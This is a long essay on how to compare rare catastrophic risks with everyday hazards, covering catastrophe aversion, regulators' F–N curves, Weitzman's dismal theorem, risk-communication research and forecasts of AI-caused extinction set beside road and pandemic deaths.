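| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| They draw lots and the loser dies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
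| Each tosses a coin and dies on tails | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin decides for both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who wants to share risk fairly would prefer two separate coins to Ann's certain death. Keeney assumed that the value of an outcome, u, depends only on how many people die. The preference for two coins then means:

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), and therefore ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

Under the second inequality, an even chance of two deaths or none is better than one certain death. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite preference, so on Keeney's assumption nobody can consistently hold both.

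Drawing lots is fair and never kills both people, but a formula that counts only deaths can't distinguish it from condemning Ann, since exactly one person dies either way. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later separated the fairness of the process from the fairness of the result. Drawing lots is fair beforehand but leaves one person dead and the other alive. The single coin is fair both before and after, but is the most catastrophic arrangement in the table.

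Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* identifies this as a serious limit, because real catastrophes kill people together. Catastrophe aversion and risk equity can still conflict when risks are linked. For example, tankers of chlorine might pass through either a town of 10,000 people or a village of 100, and a leak in either place would kill everyone there. If the town road has one leak in a million years and the village road has one in 10,000, expected deaths are 0.01 a year on both routes. A catastrophe-averse planner would choose the village, exposing each resident to 100 times the risk a town resident would have faced.

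The public may well accept some extra deaths to avoid a catastrophe. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton et al., 1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person with independent risks that would kill one person on average. The results suggest that most people are averse to catastrophe in such choices and would sooner accept the certain death. This is useful evidence of what people want, but a regulator can't use it to determine how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid a catastrophe.

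### Harms that a death toll leaves out

A billion deaths at once would do damage that 1,000 deaths a year would not. Hospitals are a small-scale example. A region with 100 intensive care beds can easily treat 1,000 patients a year who each need a bed for a week, if they arrive evenly through the year. If all 1,000 arrive in the same week, 900 will not get a bed that week. Survivors of a global disaster might lose the farms, power stations and governments that kept them alive.

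These are reasons to fear large events, but many of the extra deaths belong in the estimated death toll. If the figure of a billion already includes people who would starve after the disaster, raising it to a power counts them twice. If it leaves them out, the true expected toll is above 1,000 a year, so the two hazards don't have equal expected deaths.

Societies also learn from small accidents. Engineers have made roads and cars safer by studying many thousands of car crashes. Starr's method depended on this process of trial, error and correction, so it fails for an event that happens once in a million years, and fails completely for one that leaves nobody to learn from it. Being unable to learn this way is a good reason to take precautions before the first disaster, but it doesn't make each death in that disaster count for more.

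The best-known argument that the largest catastrophes are special comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for a billion more years, so the second war could prevent almost all of human history.

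Parfit compares peace with two possible wars, one that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more than that. Measured in deaths, the step from the first war to the second is only about 1 percent as bad as the step from peace to the first. Squaring the tolls raises that to about 2 percent. Penalizing large tolls more steeply therefore hardly captures Parfit's point, which concerns people who would never be born.

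Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, 12,500 times the number of people alive today. The billion-death hazard would leave seven billion survivors, so Parfit's argument applies to it only insofar as it might lead to extinction. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 100 billion future lives, or 100 times the number of people the hazard would kill directly.

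That multiplier depends heavily on its assumptions. If other dangers gave humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, its expected future would be about 1,000 years instead of a million, and the loss of future lives would add only a tenth to the direct toll. Some philosophers also deny that preventing a birth harms anyone, and on that view the 100 trillion should not be in the calculation. Someone who agrees may still think it a great loss if everything earlier generations built came to nothing.

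### How regulators draw the line

Safety regulators cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Some of them put their answer into a frequency–number curve, or F–N curve, which plots the exceedance probability for N deaths against N. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph:

chance of N or more deaths ≤ C/N^a

C sets the height of the line and a sets its slope. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer if the slope is 1, and 100 times rarer if the slope is 2.

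Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) fixed one point on its line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which treats an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's later guidance for inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extended the line from that point with a slope of 1. The Dutch line for industrial sites, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* sets out, has a slope of 2 and a C of 1 in 1,000, so its limit for 50 deaths is 0.001/50², or 1 in 2.5 million a year.

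| Deaths in one accident | British limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25 billion |

On the British line, an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, and so does one that kills 500 people once in 50,000 years. The line therefore gives large and small accidents equal weight. On the Dutch line, expected deaths fall from 0.00002 a year for an accident that kills 50 people to 0.000002 for one that kills 500. TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to large accidents.

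The 500-fold gap in the first row exaggerates how much stricter the Dutch were. The British figure is the limit of tolerable risk, and operators below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch figure was a reference value that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. The British figure came from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements, and neither figure came from a theory of what deaths are worth.

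A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a different rule, which adds three standard deviations to the expected yearly deaths. If 1,000 people a year die independently of one another, the standard deviation is about 32 and the total is about 1,100. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths has the same expected deaths, but the standard deviation is a million and the total is about three million. The rule would count the second hazard as some 2,700 times as serious as the first. The committee meant its rule for national hazards such as floods, but the example shows that a modest-looking allowance for large accidents can greatly change how two hazards compare.

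Both countries have moved away from these formulas. The British guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, noted that research had questioned explicit penalties for scale, and it favoured expected deaths. Under a Dutch law in force since 2024, authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, but the law no longer prescribes an F–N curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). An official review had found that the curves meant little to administrators and citizens, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020). The new approach maps the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. However, Provincie Zuid-Holland (2024) was still using the old reference value to decide which building plans needed closer attention.

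None of these lines can determine how to rank asteroid impacts against road deaths. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even a burst dam. Extended to a billion deaths, the British line would allow one such event in 100 billion years, and the asteroid estimate that opened this comparison is 100,000 times that frequency. A regulator can enforce a limit on a chemical plant by refusing it a licence, which is not an option for an asteroid.

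### The dismal theorem

The argument so far has assumed that expected harm is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman challenged this assumption for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where he proved what he called a dismal theorem. Under certain conditions, guaranteeing people a little more consumption in the future has unlimited value today, because they might need it in a catastrophe.

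The theorem combines two ideas. The first is that an extra dollar matters more to poor people than to rich ones. Economists measure this difference with a number called relative risk aversion, and Weitzman took 2 as a plausible value. At 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable to them.

The second idea is that uncertainty about a distribution makes its tails heavier. Suppose future consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Analysts have to estimate the width from limited data, so they average over many possible widths, including some very large ones. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. More data make the tails thinner, but they still follow a power law.

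The result depends on whether probability falls faster than value rises. In this simplified example, the chance that consumption halves s times is proportional to 1/s¹⁰, so it falls steeply as s increases.

| Times consumption halves | Share of consumption left | Relative chance | Value of one more unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 million | 0.0001 |
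| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1 |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 trillion trillion | About 100 million |

The value eventually grows faster than the probability falls, however steep the power law, so the sum over all outcomes is infinite. With a bell curve of known width, the probability would fall fast enough to keep the sum finite.

The table also shows that the infinity comes from consumption levels so low, such as a millionth of today's, that people would starve long before reaching them. Weitzman knew this, so he set a minimum below which people die, and derived it from the value society places on avoiding its own destruction. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1 percent, and one more unit of consumption there is 100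 times as valuable as at the 1 percent minimum. Setting a minimum makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends heavily on a value that nobody can measure.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem's conditions were too special to overturn ordinary cost–benefit analysis. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used a simpler model in which consumption itself, rather than its growth rate, has a power-law tail. In this model, the expected loss is infinite only if risk aversion is at least one more than the tail exponent. If the exponent is 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely. With a risk aversion of 2, each such fall does only ten times more harm, so worse outcomes add less and less to the expected loss. For the harm to grow 1,000-fold as well, risk aversion would have to reach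 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than people normally show.

Nordhaus then estimated the exponent from falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15 percent and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for those above 70 percent. Either figure keeps the expected loss finite at a risk aversion of 2. But these were national disasters, and a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them. After a global collapse there would be no such neighbours, so the true exponent for the world could be lower than any he found.

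Nordhaus also disputed the climate figures. Weitzman had assumed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, though he called these numbers wildly uncertain. He based them partly on an average of the upper limits from 22 studies. Nordhaus objected that this discards the studies' combined evidence, much as averaging the margins of error of a tiny poll and a huge one would ignore most of the people polled. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to derive an upper limit of about 12°C per doubling, and the theorem does not apply if warming has a firm upper limit.

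Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details, and the basic ideas seem the right part to keep. The infinity in his argument comes from outcomes that cannot happen, but a calculation that leaves out the worst possible outcomes can still be badly wrong.

Nordhaus offers a practical test of whether rarer events should change a plan. Suppose a city plans for earthquakes that have at least a 1 percent chance each year, and decides to allow no buildings within 100 metres of a fault. The planners would then repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1 percent, then 0.01 percent, and so on. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it rises and then settles, the rarer earthquakes matter but the analysis still works. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the calculation has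 no stable answer, and someone has to decide how safe the city should be.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If a possible loss is infinite, no probability is too small to matter. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. In a model with infinite losses, people should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He rejects this conclusion, arguing that societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

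Treating the loss as finite gives a more sensible answer. At $7.5 million per life, the value Mueller and Stewart used for terrorism, eight billion deaths would cost $60 quadrillion. Deflecting the asteroid for $10 trillion would be worthwhile if the chance of impact exceeded 1 in 6,000. Counting the 100 trillion future lives at the same value lowers the threshold to about 1 in 75 million, so the decision then depends almost entirely on how long one expects humanity to last.

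Giving equal priority to equal expected deaths is more of a problem when the harm is pure speculation. Someone could claim that an experiment has a one in a trillion chance of destroying 10²⁰ future lives, which is 100 million expected deaths. Someone else could claim a higher figure for another danger by adding a few zeros to the number of lives. A government that followed such figures would spend its whole budget on whichever danger had the highest claimed toll.

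It is better to ask what evidence supports a tiny probability than to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. A government that ignored 1,000 separate dangers at that level would be ignoring a combined chance of disaster of about 1 in 1,000. If someone claims that an experiment has a one in a trillion chance of causing a disaster, nobody has measured that chance, and the experiment may be just as likely to prevent an equally large disaster. Evidence can show that one outcome is more likely than the other. Telescopes and craters provide evidence about asteroids, so a small probability of impact deserves more attention than a larger probability that somebody made up.

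The opposite worry is that standard utility theory justifies too little sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, calculated that the theory limits how much a society may sacrifice, and that the limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. They warned that policies chosen this way can fail. Whether the limit is too low depends on how bad the catastrophe is assumed to be, which again depends on the value of the future, as in Parfit's argument.

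Many of the hazards people compare with car crashes don't raise these puzzles. A severe pandemic, for example, may have around a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and estimates of expected deaths are large enough to justify serious spending without giving extra weight to catastrophes or to people not yet born.

### What the next unit of spending would achieve

Even a perfect measure of how serious a hazard is would not show how much to spend on it, because spending should depend on how much of the harm the next dollar would prevent. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, their enormous expected harm should have no effect on the budget.

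Suppose road crashes and pandemics each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year in some country, and each death counts the same. The government has $300 million to spend in blocks of $100 million.

| Block of spending on the same hazard | Expected deaths prevented a year by road barriers | Expected deaths prevented a year by vaccine factories |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 30 | 100 |
| Second $100 million | 25 | 20 |
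| Third $100 million | 20 | 5 |

The best plan spends the first $100 million on vaccine factories and the other $200 million on road barriers, which prevents 155 expected deaths a year. Spending all $300 million on factories prevents 125, and spending it all on barriers prevents 75. The hazards are equally serious, but they deserve different amounts of money, and the better use of the next dollar changes as the government spends.

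The same distinction applies to the bathtub dispute, because the number of people who drown at home doesn't determine whether another billion dollars of counterterrorism would save anyone. A hazard expected to kill only 50 people a year can deserve the next dollar if a cheap repair would prevent half of those deaths.

British law requires operators of industrial sites to pay for a safety measure even if it costs more than its benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a new valve would halve the chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year. It would prevent 0.0025 expected deaths a year, or 0.1 over 40 years. At the £1.65 million per life that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used in 2008, the benefit is £165,000. HSE's guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit for the most dangerous sites. At that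 limit, the operator would have to fit the valve if it cost less than about £1.65 million.

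## Presenting an unprecedented risk beside everyday ones

Two hazards with the same expected deaths can look very different to the people exposed to them. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) recalls an example he wrote in 1987 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. One hazard kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. Another has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within the next decade. Both average 50 deaths a year, but Sandman thought people would probably accept the first and certainly not the second.

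He also thinks people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely. They focus on one fact and ignore or dispute the other. An average makes this worse because it merges the two into one number. A writer can keep them separate by adding one sentence saying that the second hazard has about a 99 percent chance of killing nobody next year and a 1 percent chance of killing 5,000 people.

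### What a fair comparison includes

1. Choose one population and one period for every hazard. An American's yearly risk on the roads does not belong beside the world's risk of a pandemic this century.
2. Use expected deaths throughout. For road crashes, last year's count is close enough. For a pandemic the count may be zero, so the figure has to come from a model or from experts.
3. Give the chance of a year without deaths, so that readers know how little a quiet year proves.
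4. Give the yearly chance of reaching several death tolls, from a bad year to the worst case.
5. Say whether each number comes from a count, a fitted curve, a simulation or somebody's judgment.
6. Give a range for each hazard, and set best estimates beside best estimates, never beside upper bounds.

If the range for one hazard includes the estimate for the other, the evidence does not show which kills more people on average, and the analyst should say so. The analyst can still calculate how likely the rarer hazard would have to be for the two average death tolls to be equal. Readers can then judge whether a probability that high is plausible.

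### Which comparisons people accept

Even an accurate comparison can anger people who suspect it is meant to talk them out of a worry. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) advised chemical plant managers on this problem. The client, an association of chemical manufacturers, mainly wanted the appendices, which included tables of comparative risks. Sandman later said that he and his co-authors wrote the rest of the manual to soften those appendices.

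Their chapter on the subject, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, ranks comparisons by how little they strain the public's trust.

| Rank | Kind of comparison | Example for a plant's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a legal standard, or as different people estimate it | The company's estimate beside those of the government and an environmental group |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, other solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | Burning the waste or burying it |
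| 3 | Average risk against peak risk, or one source against all sources of the same harm | The plant's share of local lung cancer |
| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or against another cause of the same disease | Lung cancer from the plant or from natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Breathing the emissions or driving to the public meeting |

The comparison with driving to the meeting comes last because it implies to the audience that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that anyone who drives has lost the right to object to the plant. Neither conclusion follows, because people also care whether a risk is voluntary, familiar, within their control and capable of causing a catastrophe, and driving differs from a pandemic in nearly all of these respects. The manual allows such comparisons, since sometimes there is no other way to make a point, but it tells managers to use them with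 extreme caution.

This ranking came from experience. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge 14 statements that the manual gave as examples, and found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the manual's ranking.

Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They were surprised that people had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well. They pointed out that the test had used a single, calm scenario, and that the statement about unrelated risks had said its only purpose was to put the risk in context. They expected such comparisons to do worse with an angry audience, or when a speaker used them to argue that a risk was acceptable.

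Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested the first of these predictions with more than 200 New Jersey residents. He repeated the original scenario and added one in which a plant manager unknown to the town faced a local conflict. The manual's ranking failed in both scenarios. More than half of the ratings were positive, and individuals' rankings varied so widely that there may be no single order.

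Slovic and colleagues had some evidence for the second prediction. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a company whose asbestos had contaminated a school. All learned that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million pupils. Some also saw a table with higher figures for everyday risks, such as 11 per million for eating peanut butter, and read an expert's opinion that the school was safe. Others saw all of this and then a second expert's objection that accepting one risk does not make another acceptable.

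| What the jurors saw | Average rating of the risk, from 1 to 7 | Share who found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The same, with the comparisons and the first expert | 2.48 | 30% |
| The same, with the second expert's objection | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made people less worried, and one page of criticism undid the whole effect. The second group read the reassuring expert as well as the table, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. But the 30 people in the first group saw the comparisons after giving their answers, and 21 then lowered their rating while nobody raised it. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and the trial was artificial.

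In a 2001 note on the manual by Covello and colleagues, Sandman conceded that research had not borne out all its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by its warning about the worst comparisons. That seems to fit the experiments. A speaker can use unrelated risks to show how large a number is, but should say that this is the only purpose. The comparison is likely to fail if listeners take it as an argument for accepting the risk.

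These studies all dealt with small, steady risks that scientists could estimate. With extinction, a comparison may also change how probable people think the event is, as it did when members of the public saw the odds of death by lightning before giving their own figures. The manual's top-ranked comparisons may therefore be more useful here than its bottom-ranked ones. Setting several estimates of the same catastrophe side by side shows readers how much the estimators disagree.

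### How Britain's risk register does it

Governments planning for many hazards often place them on a grid instead of listing expected deaths. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 95 risks, and its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), shows them on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

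| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and depends on the worst effects across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, assuming up to half the population falls ill. This format has an advantage over an annual average because a reader can see at once that a pandemic is both fairly unlikely and very serious.

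The percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because threats from hostile people change faster. An attack with a 4 percent chance over two years scores 3. At a constant rate, its chance over five years would be 9.7 percent, which would score 4 for a natural hazard. For pandemics, 5 to 25 percent over five years is about 1 to 6 percent a year, roughly in line with Madhav and colleagues' simulations.

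The likelihood also applies to only one scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition defines it as the chance that the "reasonable worst-case scenario" will happen at least once. That scenario is the worst version of the risk that officials find plausible, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. An older internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, explains that this rule stops officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

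The inquiry nevertheless called for a better approach to risk assessment, and the UK government (2025) has reported on its progress. The inquiry's main criticism was that planners had relied on single worst-case scenarios instead of considering a range. A country that prepares for one kind of pandemic can be badly unprepared for another. The older guide had also left out risks that officials thought very unlikely or had too little evidence for, and this rule would exclude many unprecedented hazards.

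The grid is weakest for extreme risks. Its lowest likelihood score covers everything from 1 in 500 over five years down to zero. Its highest impact score covers the loss of drinking water, a national power cut and anything worse, including the death of everyone in the country. The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of extinction caused by AI, averaged over the years to 2100, would fall in the same square. So would the public's answer of 1 in 30 million, although it is 900,000 times smaller than the experts'.

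AI has no square of its own on the grid. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses such risks separately. In early 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department.

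### Road traffic, pandemics and AI

For AI, the inputs are the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, as Ezra Karger gave them in the 80,000 Hours interview: 0.38 percent for superforecasters, 3 percent for AI experts and 1 in 30 million for the public after seeing other rare odds. There were 78 years between the tournament and 2100, and about eight billion people were alive. For the superforecasters, the yearly average is therefore:

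0.0038 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 390,000 deaths a year

The table sets the three AI estimates beside the World Health Organization's count of road deaths in 2025 and Madhav and colleagues' simulations of influenza and coronavirus epidemics. All figures are global.

| Hazard | Source of the number | Expected deaths a year | Chance of a year without deaths | Yearly chance of 8 million deaths or more | Yearly chance of 80 million deaths or more |
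|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Count | 1.16 million | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Pandemics | Simulation | 2.5 million | About 90%, ignoring epidemics that kill fewer than about 1,400 | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Extinction caused by AI, superforecasters | Judgment | 390,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| The same, AI experts | Judgment | 3.1 million | 99.96% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2,600 |
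| The same, public after seeing rare odds | Judgment | 3 | Almost 100% | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 2.3 billion |

The chances in the last two columns are the same for AI because those rows count only extinction, which would kill everyone, and leave out lesser disasters. The superforecasters also gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the experts gave 12 percent. Including the lesser disasters would add at least 170,000 expected deaths a year on the superforecasters' figures and 900,000 on the experts'.

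Estimates of annual deaths vary far more for AI than for road accidents or pandemics. The WHO's two recent figures for road deaths are within 3 percent of each other. Estimates for pandemics run from a few hundred thousand deaths a year to a few million. For AI, the tournament's estimates run from three to three million. A follow-up study of people who disagreed sharply about AI extends the range further, since the worried group's 20 percent would mean about 20 million expected deaths a year. The tournament's forecasts are also old. Participants last changed them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups in the tournament underestimated AI's later progress in mathematics.

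Dividing by 78 assumes that the danger was the same in 2023 as it will be in 2099, but the superforecasters expected it to rise. Their median forecasts put the risk at 0.0001 percent by 2030, 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100, so the average annual risk is much higher in the later periods.

| Period | Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
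| 2030 to 2050 | About 0.03% | 120,000 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.35% | 560,000 |

On these figures, the average of 390,000 is far too high for the 2020s and too low for the second half of the century. Anyone comparing AI with road deaths should therefore say which years they mean. Evidence that AI is less dangerous than traffic today does little to show that it will be less dangerous than traffic over this century.

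The ranking depends on which row for AI the reader believes. With the experts' median, extinction caused by AI comes first, ahead of pandemics and roads. With the superforecasters' median, it comes last, at about a third of the road toll. With the public's lower answer, it averages about as many deaths a year as sharks cause. Someone who cites the table to show that AI matters less than road safety is only restating the superforecasters' opinion, which gives an expert who disagrees no reason to change their mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict unprecedented events.

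It is more useful to state the probability at which the order changes. Extinction caused by AI would match road deaths if its chance by 2100 were:

1,160,000 × 78 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.1 percent

It would match the simulated pandemics at 2.4 percent. People can then debate whether the chance is above or below roughly 1 percent by looking at how AI might cause extinction and what might stop it. Adding more familiar causes of death to the table would not help them.

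The superforecasters and the experts may agree on what to do even if they rank the risks differently. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the extinction risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Karger suggests that groups whose forecasts differ tenfold might still support the same policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm.

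### Two public claims, rewritten

The KFF Health News article of January 2020, which set 26 coronavirus deaths beside 6,600 from influenza, is a clear case of dismissing a new hazard because few people had died. Its comparison fails most of the steps above. The 26 was a worldwide count of reported deaths, while the 6,600 was an estimate for the United States. One figure covered the first weeks of an outbreak and the other most of a winter. Both covered only deaths so far, and the comparison gave no chance of a much larger toll. Using only what people knew that week, the writer could have said:

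> Influenza has killed an estimated 6,600 Americans this winter, and a flu vaccine is worth having. The new coronavirus has killed 26 people so far, but that count cannot show how many it will kill, because each patient appears to infect about two others. SARS, a related virus, killed 774 people before it died out. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions. It is too early to say how this outbreak will compare with either.

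This version doesn't rank the diseases, because nobody had a reliable probability for the larger outcomes in January 2020. Saying so would have prepared readers better for March without weakening the advice about vaccination.

The opposite mistake appeared in 2016. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) cited a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. They wrote that, if that figure was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The Atlantic put the comparison in a subtitle. In *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, Geier (2016) repeated it for Fortune's readers alongside an American's yearly chance of dying in a crash, 1 in 9,395.

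The arithmetic was fine, but Sandman recounts that the Stern Review had assumed the 0.1 percent, rather than estimated it, to model how much weight to give future generations. After a critic pointed this out on Tumblr, the researchers published a correction and The Atlantic changed its article. The magazine's note then misprinted the figure as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high. Sandman mentions a similar case from 2004, when journalists reported 2 to 7.4 million deaths as an official American prediction for a bird flu pandemic, although the figures came from an economist running assumptions through a model.

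The claim also spread to Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, which says you are at least 9.5 times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a crash. It adds that a meteorite is more likely to kill you than lightning. That was a reasonable reading of the asteroid estimates from the 1990s, but based on the later figure of 91 asteroid deaths a year, lightning is much more likely to kill you.

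An accurate version of the extinction claim would be longer and less striking:

An American has about a 1 in 9,400 chance of dying in a car crash each year, according to accident records. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of human extinction. If it were 1 in 1,000, as one economic model assumed, extinction would be about nine times as likely to kill an American as a crash. Forecasts from 2022 average out at about 1 in 1,300 a year among experts and 1 in 7,800 among superforecasters. Members of the public who had first seen the odds of other rare events gave an answer equivalent to about 1 in 1.2 billion a year.

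The original claim may be true. The experts' median estimate, from six years later, would make extinction about seven times as likely as a fatal crash. The mistake was to present an assumption as if it had as much evidence behind it as a count of accidents. Anyone who now asserted that car crashes are far more likely than extinction would be making the same mistake.

Sandman points out that the researchers didn't need the comparison. People wear seat belts even though they know a fatal crash is unlikely, so a low probability alone doesn't justify taking no precautions against nuclear war or a pandemic. This argument holds even if extinction is less likely than a car crash and no one knows its exact probability.
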